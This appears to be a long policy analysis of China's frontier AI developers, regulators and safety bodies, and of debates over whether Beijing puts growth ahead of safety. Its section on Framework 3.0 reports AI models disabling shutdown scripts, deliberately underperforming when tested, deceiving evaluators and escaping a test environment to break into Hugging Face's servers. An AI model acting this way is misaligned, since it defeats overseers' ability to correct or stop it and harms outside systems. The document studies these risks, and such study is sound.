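# Chinese frontier AI developers and the state: competition, industry influence and safety commitments

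## China's leading AI developers and the state bodies that oversee them

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems are nearly all American or Chinese. In China, private firms do most of this work. Several ministries and committees in Beijing regulate these firms, local governments compete to attract them, and state-backed laboratories build and test their own models. A group of leading companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and two months later China presented a national network for AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

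A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level rises quickly, so a model can be called frontier only as of a given date. On 23 October 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared this with 53 for the American models Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi was plainly at the frontier on that index that week. Results on single tests can be more mixed. Qwen4-Max, launched in November by the Chinese internet group Alibaba, scored just above Opus 5.5 on one coding test (75.7 to 74.2) and well below it on another (48.5 to 59.6), according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

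A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what it produces from a given input. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, call a model open-weight if anyone may download, use and modify its weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall their copies, and filters on its own servers do not apply to them. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the company's service, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the service.

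### Nine developers

Nine companies recur in the debate. Four are large internet groups that can fund AI with money from their other businesses, and five are start-ups whose business is AI.

| Developer | Ownership | Main income | Main models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed company | E-commerce, cloud computing | Qwen (Qwen4-Max, November 2026) | Many models, but not the current flagship |
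| ByteDance | Privately held | Advertising and shopping on its apps | Doubao (2025) | Some models (2025) |
| Tencent | Listed company | WeChat, games, cloud, advertising | Hy (Hy4, November 2026) | Yes, including the flagship |
| Baidu | Listed company | Search advertising, cloud | Ernie (Ernie 4.5, 2025) | Some flagships, since June 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Founder-controlled, with a state fund among the shareholders | Paid access to its models; investors' capital | DeepSeek V4 and V4.1 (2026) | Yes |
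| Moonshot AI | Start-up with private investors | Paid access to its models | Kimi (K3.1 Pro, October 2026) | Yes, including the flagship |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Listed in Hong Kong | AI services | GLM (GLM-5.2, 2026) | Yes |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | AI services | MiniMax M series (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| StepFun | Start-up with private investors | AI services | Step (2025) | Yes (2025) |

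The internet groups build AI into products that people already use. Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, found Alibaba's AI services in its shopping site Taobao, its food delivery service Ele.me and its workplace tool DingTalk. ByteDance has added AI to its short-video app, Douyin, and its office software, Lark. Alibaba also rents out computing power and has 35.8 per cent of the Chinese AI cloud market, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. A cloud company can give a model away and still earn money from customers who need servers to run it.

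The start-ups have no such cushion. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four analysts who contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), attended July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He wrote that text models and general assistants earn little in China, and that video generation is the main exception. Growth comes from customers abroad. Moonshot sets its prices with those customers in mind. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5.

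Investors have nonetheless valued these companies very highly. In mid-June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported valuations of about $95 billion for Zhipu, $59 billion for DeepSeek, $30 billion for Moonshot and just under $18 billion for MiniMax.

DeepSeek is unusual among China's leading AI developers. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). In its first outside funding round, in June 2026, it raised about 50 billion yuan, some 20 billion of it from Liang himself. The other investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. According to The Decoder, the one exception was China's state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. Graylin's description of DeepSeek as partially state-owned is therefore correct, but Liang still runs the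 company.

Graylin also wrote that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests on its standing as a national champion. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, relay estimates that the company's gross margin on tokens is up to 90 per cent. Both can be true, because a high margin on cheap tokens can still fall far short of a return on a $59 billion valuation. Liang told investors before the June round that research and artificial general intelligence came ahead of short-term profit.

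Most of the nine developers release their models' weights, though not always at launch. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and released the weights on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights within days, but released them on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). DeepSeek runs hosted services and also publishes weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In December it set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable future models.

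Baidu and Alibaba have changed course on open models, in opposite directions. Baidu's chief executive was among the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released Ernie 4.5 openly. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to competition from rivals' free models, which were attracting developers. Alibaba, whose model family became the most downloaded on the hosting site Hugging Face in September 2025, kept Qwen4-Max closed. It said smaller versions would be available soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

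The field also includes developers outside these nine. In October 2026, the top open model on the Artificial Analysis ranking came from Xiaomi, which is better known for phones.

### Private firms, local money and state laboratories

Since 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI service with China's internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. These filings are the best public evidence against the view, common in foreign commentary, that Chinese AI is a government project. Qian analysed more than 6,000 of them, up to November 2025, and found that private companies accounted for most of the models in every year. State actors had become more active but remained secondary. The telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom had three and five models, and the computing group Inspur had seven. Many of the others were narrow-purpose models from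 universities, hospitals and local governments, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University.

The registry lists model families and leaves out most updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. It also leaves out military research and anything a company uses only in-house, and a count of its entries does not measure the models' quality. When Meinhardt and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, in December 2025, 22 Chinese open releases ranked above the best open model from an American laboratory. All 22 came from five private firms: Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the delivery company Meituan. A large secret state programme would not appear in either source, but private firms clearly lead among models that the public can use.

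Much of the state's support for AI developers is local. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 per cent of the models that companies have developed or deployed, and cities and districts there offer developers money. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, offers 50 million yuan for certain foundation models. Some local governments also provide vouchers for computing time. These sums are significant for a small developer. MiniMax, for example, reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model.

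Qian concludes from this that filing, which the central regulator designed as a check on AI services, has become a target for district governments. Local officials cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation, and the subsidies give companies a reason to file more of them.

Besides money, Graylin lists office space, some computing capacity and access to city and provincial leaders, which is often the most valuable part of the offer. Those leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Attracting a successful AI company can improve the first three. Concern for social stability gives officials a reason to worry about what a chatbot tells the public, but much less reason to worry about a model that helps someone abroad break into a computer network.

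Besides the companies, two state-backed laboratories train large models and appear often in accounts of Chinese AI safety: the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, highlighted both. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the InternLM family of open-weight models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. It has also published SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. BAAI has its own evaluation platform, FlagEval. The survey rated BAAI more highly for bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss extreme risks than for its technical safety research.

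Both laboratories exist mainly to advance Chinese AI, and safety is only part of their work. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, pointed out that the Shanghai laboratory is at once a model developer, a government-supported institute, a commercial operation and a potential evaluator of competing models.

### Who does what in the state

China has no dedicated AI law in force. It governs AI through a cybersecurity law, several sets of administrative rules and a growing number of technical standards, and it divides the work among existing state bodies. *AI laws and regulation in China*, an overview by the law firm CMS, names the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the lead authority. The CAC writes most of the rules for online AI services, runs enforcement campaigns against misuse and keeps the list of services that have completed their filing. A company must satisfy the CAC before it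 can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) develops the AI industry, sets technical standards and promotes the use of AI in factories and other businesses. Much of its expertise is in a research institute under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has tested AI products since 2018. CAICT manages the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include private companies and universities. The AIIA issued the 2024 safety commitments.

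TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, produces most of the technical standards for safety and security. It belongs to China's official standards body. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles national standardisation for AI products more broadly. TC260's standards are often formally voluntary, but CMS notes that companies still use such standards as a reference for compliance because they indicate the direction of regulation.

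Three other bodies matter at particular points:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments. It also joined the CAC and five other bodies in issuing the 2023 rules on generative AI, so the planners had a hand in the main regulation from the start.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees the national guidelines on AI ethics.
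- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. In October 2026 it proposed that companies should need approval before they share frontier models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm over this was overblown, because the proposal provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies.

MIIT is the clearest case of a ministry that both promotes and polices an industry. This is ordinary in China, where ministries answer to a central leadership that sets goals for both growth and safety, and no AI law assigns the two to separate agencies. Triolo sees the same pattern in semiconductors and biotechnology, where Beijing relies on overlapping institutions that mix research, industrial policy and standards. For MIIT, testing also helps promote the industry, because buyers are more likely to adopt a product that has passed a recognised test.

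CAICT's evaluation platform, Fangsheng, works this way. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part largely because a good score helps them win customers. They therefore submit to testing without a legal order. But CAICT is testing members of an alliance that it manages, on behalf of a ministry whose job is to help them grow, so it may be slow to publish a result that hurts a leading firm. An important limit on this arrangement is that the CAC, not MIIT, controls entry to the public chatbot market, and the CAC is not responsible for the industry's growth.

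### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, so the choice of translation can change the meaning of a sentence.

In early 2024, TC260 issued a document on how companies should test generative AI services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated its title as "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". TC260 later turned the document into a national standard, whose English title begins "Basic security requirements". A Western reader will probably take a "safety" standard to mean tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, and a "security" standard to mean data protection and control of information.

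According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the tests in the 2024 document cover bias, privacy violations and political control over what the model produces. An early draft also mentioned deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

The Chinese term *anquan* can refer to either content security or loss of control. Content security, which includes political control of outputs, means keeping what a model produces within the state's political and information rules. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. A model could pass every content test and still resist being shut down, while an obedient model could fail by answering a question about a forbidden subject.

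What "safety" covers varies between Chinese AI documents and tests, and it is not always censorship. TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, lists loss of human control and lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons among its risks. CAICT's Fangsheng tests combine both kinds of concern. They check for violent content and breaches of "public order and morality", but also for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers, which may reflect a worry about loss of control.

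People close to the regulators told Graylin in July 2026 that, for officials, safety in practice meant security and information control. Triolo, at the same conference, saw signs that the meaning was starting to widen towards the dangers that Western researchers discuss. This disagreement recurs in most of the debate on Chinese AI policy. It bears directly on CnAISDA, which China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and try to reduce the risks of advanced AI. When CnAISDA was created, the CAC already controlled market entry, MIIT already ran tests and local governments were paying companies to move faster. It is unclear what a safety body can do when the state wants growth and the companies want to catch up.

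## The view that growth outranks safety in Chinese AI policy

One answer is that CnAISDA can do whatever does not slow Chinese companies down. On this view, China's leaders support AI safety work when it requires little sacrifice, but put growth first when the two conflict. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for this view. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, and concludes that the government's backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation".

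This is a hedged claim about the government's motives. The three researchers do not doubt the sincerity of the scientists behind the association. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. Singer and colleagues count the creation of CnAISDA as a victory for Yao and a small group of like-minded experts. They are less sure that the leaders who gave these experts a platform share the experts' alarm. The stronger claim, that Beijing backs safety only where it barely slows growth, goes beyond their conclusion but rests largely on their evidence.

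### The argument

The argument starts with what the leadership rewards. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Xi was pressing for the rapid spread of AI through the economy and for self-sufficiency in chips and software as well as models. The preference for growth predates DeepSeek's success. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, when the economy was recovering from the Covid lockdowns.

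Lower-level officials also have reason to put growth first, because their superiors judge them mostly on it. An official who delayed a promising model for safety tests would risk jobs and tax revenue, and would get credit only if the model threatened domestic order.

Seriously testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, or resists being shut down, before launch takes engineers, time and computing power, and Chinese developers are short of computing power. People in the industry told Graylin in July 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and that developers still train frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Several of them also told him that American chip restrictions harm safety, because a laboratory with few resources is more likely to skimp on testing. They have an obvious interest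 in saying so, but they are also admitting that testing is among the first things developers drop when computing power is scarce.

This step has become dated since June 2025 because it assumes that Chinese companies are well behind. By October 2026, Moonshot's best model was close to the leading American ones. A narrower gap could make Beijing more willing to accept a delay of a few weeks. But it could also make the delay do more harm to Chinese companies, which now compete with American ones for the same foreign customers. The growth-first argument holds only if the second effect is larger, which nobody has shown.

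Even if binding tests are too expensive, the government has a reason to want a safety body. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and other countries followed. Much of the discussion of extreme risks then moved to meetings among these institutes, outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to negotiate. CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions without its own staff or budget, gave China a body to send to these meetings without placing new duties on companies. Singer and colleagues call it a "passport" to these conversations.

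They also point to smaller signs that the intended audience was foreign. The association made its first public appearance in Paris, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. A body that deals with foreigners would naturally have an English website, so these details are weak evidence of how worried the leadership is, but they do support the narrower point that CnAISDA's founders built it for diplomacy.

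### What the plans count

The government's own plans are the best evidence of its priorities. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its two numerical targets both concern adoption. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not define this rate, so it is unclear what would count as missing the targets.

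The main part of the plan has 14 items. The first six cover the areas of use and contain 17 tasks. The next seven cover what AI developers and users need, including data, computing power, skilled staff and open-source software. The last item, a single paragraph, covers safety. The State Council asks for work against the risks of opaque models, algorithmic bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It also asks for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The paragraph contains no number or deadline and names no responsible agency. The NDRC is responsible for coordinating the whole plan.

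The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, has a similar balance. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has translated the full text as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Three of its 62 chapters deal mainly with AI, data and computing. They cover the supply of computing power and algorithms, the use of AI across the economy, and regulation. Rules on AI risk take up part of one section in the third of these chapters, where the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments and to manage AI risks over a system's whole life. Four later chapters on national and public security cover subjects from grain reserves to workplace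 accidents but do not mention AI.

The plan also lists 20 headline indicators, none of which measures AI safety. One is the core digital industries' share of the economy, which is to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030.

The plan's economic focus and the lack of an accepted unit for measuring AI safety only partly explain why it has no AI safety target. Eight of its 20 indicators are binding, including those for air quality, forest cover and grain capacity. The digital target is only "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects it to be met but does not oblige anyone to meet it. Chinese planners therefore already know how to set binding numerical targets for safeguards. They could have required, for example, that outside testers examine a certain share of the most capable models before release.

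Other 2026 statements from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) follow the same pattern. Its head, Zheng Shanjie, said in March that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030, according to CGTN's *China's AI-related industries will grow to over 10 trillion yuan* (2026). The NDRC's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), its annual account to the legislature, measures the past year's progress in AI by use. Daily queries to large models had risen 30-fold during 2025, and the number of users had passed 600 million. The headline objectives for 2026 begin with economic growth of 4.5 to 5 per cent. None of them mentions AI, so the lack of an AI safety goal is weak evidence that the agency puts growth ahead of safety.

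Plans for particular industries also include numerical targets. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET), includes a goal of selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". The next sentence contains a promise to improve safety and security governance, but no figure.

Technical standards are a partial exception, because some of them cover security. China has led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 are for uses such as smart cities and factories, and the other 29 are general standards on subjects including data governance and security. Chinese officials have also drafted a guideline with other countries on the risks of generative AI. The risks they named were deepfakes and model "poisoning",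 which usually means corrupting a model's training data.

The plans' repeated instruction on AI safety fits the growth-first view less well. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Almost the same words appear in AI Plus four months later and in the Five-Year Plan the following March. Officials would have had little reason to keep writing this instruction into domestic plans if they saw safety purely as a matter for diplomats. But unlike the adoption targets, it gives local officials nothing specific to deliver.

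### How the view has changed since 2025

Singer and colleagues suggested the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of their argument, since it would show how seriously top leaders took frontier risks and whether concrete commitments followed. Afterwards, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, they asked whether CnAISDA reflected a national commitment or was "mostly talk".

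The three researchers thought it was closer to talk, and concluded that frontier safety was "a secondary priority" to development and growth. In his speech, Premier Li announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, part of a foreign policy increasingly centred on spreading AI to other countries. CnAISDA held well-attended panels and reissued the industry's 2024 safety commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join the second round. A year earlier, a meeting of the party leadership had called for an "AI safety supervision" system, and many observers had expected a Chinese institute that would test models. But CnAISDA was mainly a platform for meeting foreigners.

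The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has spent money and computing power on the kind of risk that Western institutes study. With the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing frontier risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. This work is consistent with the view that growth outranks safety, because the tests did not oblige any company to change or delay a model.

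By July 2026 the two specialists who wrote about safety at that year's conference had taken the argument in different directions. Graylin strengthened it. Writing with colleagues, he reported that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He expected foreign proposals about loss of control to fail, and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI was more likely to succeed. If he is right about the companies, their safety practices depend almost entirely on what the state requires.

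Triolo revised the view. He thought attention to safety had grown a good deal, and he called Xi's remarks on it at the conference groundbreaking. In his account, China had largely accepted that frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions and still had to decide how to divide the work among them. Yet he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory, perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, could legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision.

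### What should be true if the view is right

Someone who believes Chinese AI policy puts growth first can explain away any number of speeches and research papers on safety, because they require little sacrifice. The view is useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong, and three such predictions follow from it.

If growth outranks safety, regulators would seldom or never refuse or delay a frontier model because of what it could do in a cyberattack or a weapons programme. A single well-documented delay on those grounds would be strong evidence against the view. Refusals over political content would not count against it, since content control serves a goal that the leadership already ranks highly.

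If growth outranks safety, companies would also be expected to disclose little about their safety tests, because publishing takes effort and can embarrass them, and nobody forces them to. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, a 2024 international pledge to publish safety frameworks, had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven among foreign signatories, so weak disclosure in China would support the view only if it were clearly worse than elsewhere, or if officials had discouraged companies from publishing.

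Finally, if this view is right, China should have no independent tester with its own staff and budget and a right to examine models before release. This is the most informative of the three predictions, because creating such a body would require the state to spend money and overrule companies it wants to succeed. Singer and colleagues wrote in their follow-up that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that the leadership was focused on frontier risks.

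### When the state's own security is at stake

The growth-first view is least reliable for predicting what Beijing would do if it felt threatened. The state introduced its security assessment for public chatbots during a race with American companies, and it accepted the burden because it cares about political control. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the same collection as Graylin and Triolo, noted that the content rules had not kept DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu from building competitive models. Her point suggests that checks before launch may slow companies less than the growth-first view assumes, although a test for dangerous abilities could take much longer than a test of political answers.

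More recently, in July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. A strict rule would be expensive for companies that depend on foreign customers for growth. Laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. He thought they might not yet know of the policy, officials might disagree about it, or the planned restriction might be narrow. The Ministry of Commerce's October proposal would approve open-source technologies automatically, which fits the explanation that the restriction is narrow.

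Comprehensive legislation may come next. On 3 November the NDRC said that China would speed up work on a basic AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026). The NDRC also coordinates AI Plus, so the announcement may mean that its planners now see safety rules as necessary for growth, or that they want to keep those rules from hindering it.

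Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a major AI incident could quickly turn the leadership's attention from innovation back to risk. They added that such an incident could now begin in a Chinese laboratory, and that leaders would probably worry more about a failure affecting domestic users than about one in a foreign product that most citizens cannot access. Beijing could then build on its existing controls, since the CAC could probably add tests for dangerous abilities to its filing procedure before any new law was ready.

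## The view that China's leaders take loss of control seriously and are building rules for it

Other observers think China's leaders already worry about losing control of AI and have begun preparing rules to prevent it. Their main evidence is official language. In 2021 the demand that AI stay under human control appeared in a non-binding ethics code. In July 2026 Xi made the same demand in Shanghai, and in November the party's main theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

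The Beijing group Concordia AI reads official texts closely for signs of what regulators will do next. It publishes regular briefings, listed in *AI Safety in China*, and an annual report, whose 2026 edition came out in July. After the Politburo's study session in April 2025, *AI Safety in China #20* noted an "intensified focus on AI development and safety" and suggested that new standards or regulations might come sooner, but it did not predict a particular rule.

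The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, is more confident. Its three-page *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that, in its view, show that China wants to coordinate with other countries. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about "reckless competition among countries".

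MIRI chose statements that support its case and did not compare them with what Chinese regulators have done. It also has a reason to interpret the statements optimistically, because a halt would achieve little without China. Its collection is good evidence that Chinese officials are willing to talk about extreme risks, but much weaker evidence that they will impose burdens on Chinese companies.

### Scientists with a hearing in Beijing

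Three of the people MIRI quotes, Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, are among the leaders of CnAISDA and have advised or worked for state institutions for years. Yao has continued to warn of existential risk since his 2024 speech in Shanghai. In June 2025 he said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has given the strongest warnings. He told the Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that a superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and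 no practical method for doing so.

The state has not silenced him. In February 2026 a commentator from *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence and a proposed temporary ban on developing it. China Daily, an official English-language newspaper, published the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". But the government has not adopted his position. When American AI executives called for a slower pace that September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

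MIRI counts Xue, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, among those worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the remark it quotes is about institutions. On the same panel as Zeng, he called existing agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethics code, so his influence on official language is easier to trace than his estimate of the danger.

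### Five years of official wording

That code, the ethical norms for "new generation" AI, came from an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. The committee wrote that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. Xi used almost identical wording in 2026, so the phrase alone is poor evidence of new alarm. Who repeated it and what they added are better evidence.

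In July 2024 the party's Central Committee, at its Third Plenum, called for "oversight systems to ensure AI safety". The instruction had far more authority than the ethics code but was much less specific. Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", officials could have complied by tightening control over what chatbots say.

Two months later, TC260 published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework states that it cannot be ruled out that future AI systems will acquire resources, copy themselves, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a framework.

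In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The readout called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which Concordia AI considered among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level document to that date. It also used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which Concordia AI had not seen the government apply to AI before. But the readout did not mention artificial general intelligence or even generative AI, and the guest lecturer was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public.

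In September 2025, TC260 made the scenario more concrete in version 2.0 of the framework, where loss of control could follow a sudden leap in a system's intelligence. TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Its proposed countermeasures, as described by Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, include keeping the final decision with humans at critical stages and having developers build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also proposed grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its purpose and how widely people use it. The second edition has more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to an instruction manual and the first edition to a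 declaration.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, according to The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour and to recover from it, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. This is narrower than the scenario in the framework, since an agent that deletes the wrong files would count even if it wasn't seeking power. But engineers could carry out these duties, and regulators could check that they had.

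In July, in his first speech at the World AI Conference, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He repeated the Politburo's three systems, added laws and regulations, and said their purpose was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. For officials, this established that *anquan* also covers control over the AI system itself, which earlier party texts had left open.

### What version 3.0 of the framework contains

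TC260 released the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released", 2026). The framework treats loss of control partly as something that has already begun. In the preface, TC260 says AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process could exceed what humans can predict and control.

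The list of risks now includes models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives reported examples. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Another broke out of its test environment to improve its score and entered a real outside system.

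That last example closely matches an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), a commentary on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, describes the incident in detail. OpenAI's researchers had loosened the safety restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model to measure their full hacking ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models exploited a vulnerability to get online, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, though he also quoted sceptics.

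Version 3.0 also contains an appendix on managing agents and a commitment to study shared guidelines for "catastrophic" AI risks. Yet in the opening statement of principles, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and describes preventing safety risks as the starting point and goal of its work, so regulators can cite the statement in support of either priority.

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026), the *Qiushi* essay of 16 November, has the starkest wording of the series. It states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and the resulting dangers could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage eleven days later in a shorter article on the challenges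 of AI governance, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

The essay's proposals are much milder than its description of the problem. Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Qing Yuan also calls for legal and technical safeguards to keep AI under human control, but proposes no limit on what a developer may build.

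### Who has to obey

In a talk published in *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI divides Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Most of the texts on loss of control are in the less binding layers or apply only to officials.

| Text | Kind of document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | Expert committee's guidance | Nobody |
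| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Party decision | Party and state officials |
| Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Technical guidance from TC260 | Nobody |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Instruction from the party leadership | Party and state officials |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Administrative guidance from the CAC and other bodies | Developers, but without the force of a regulation |
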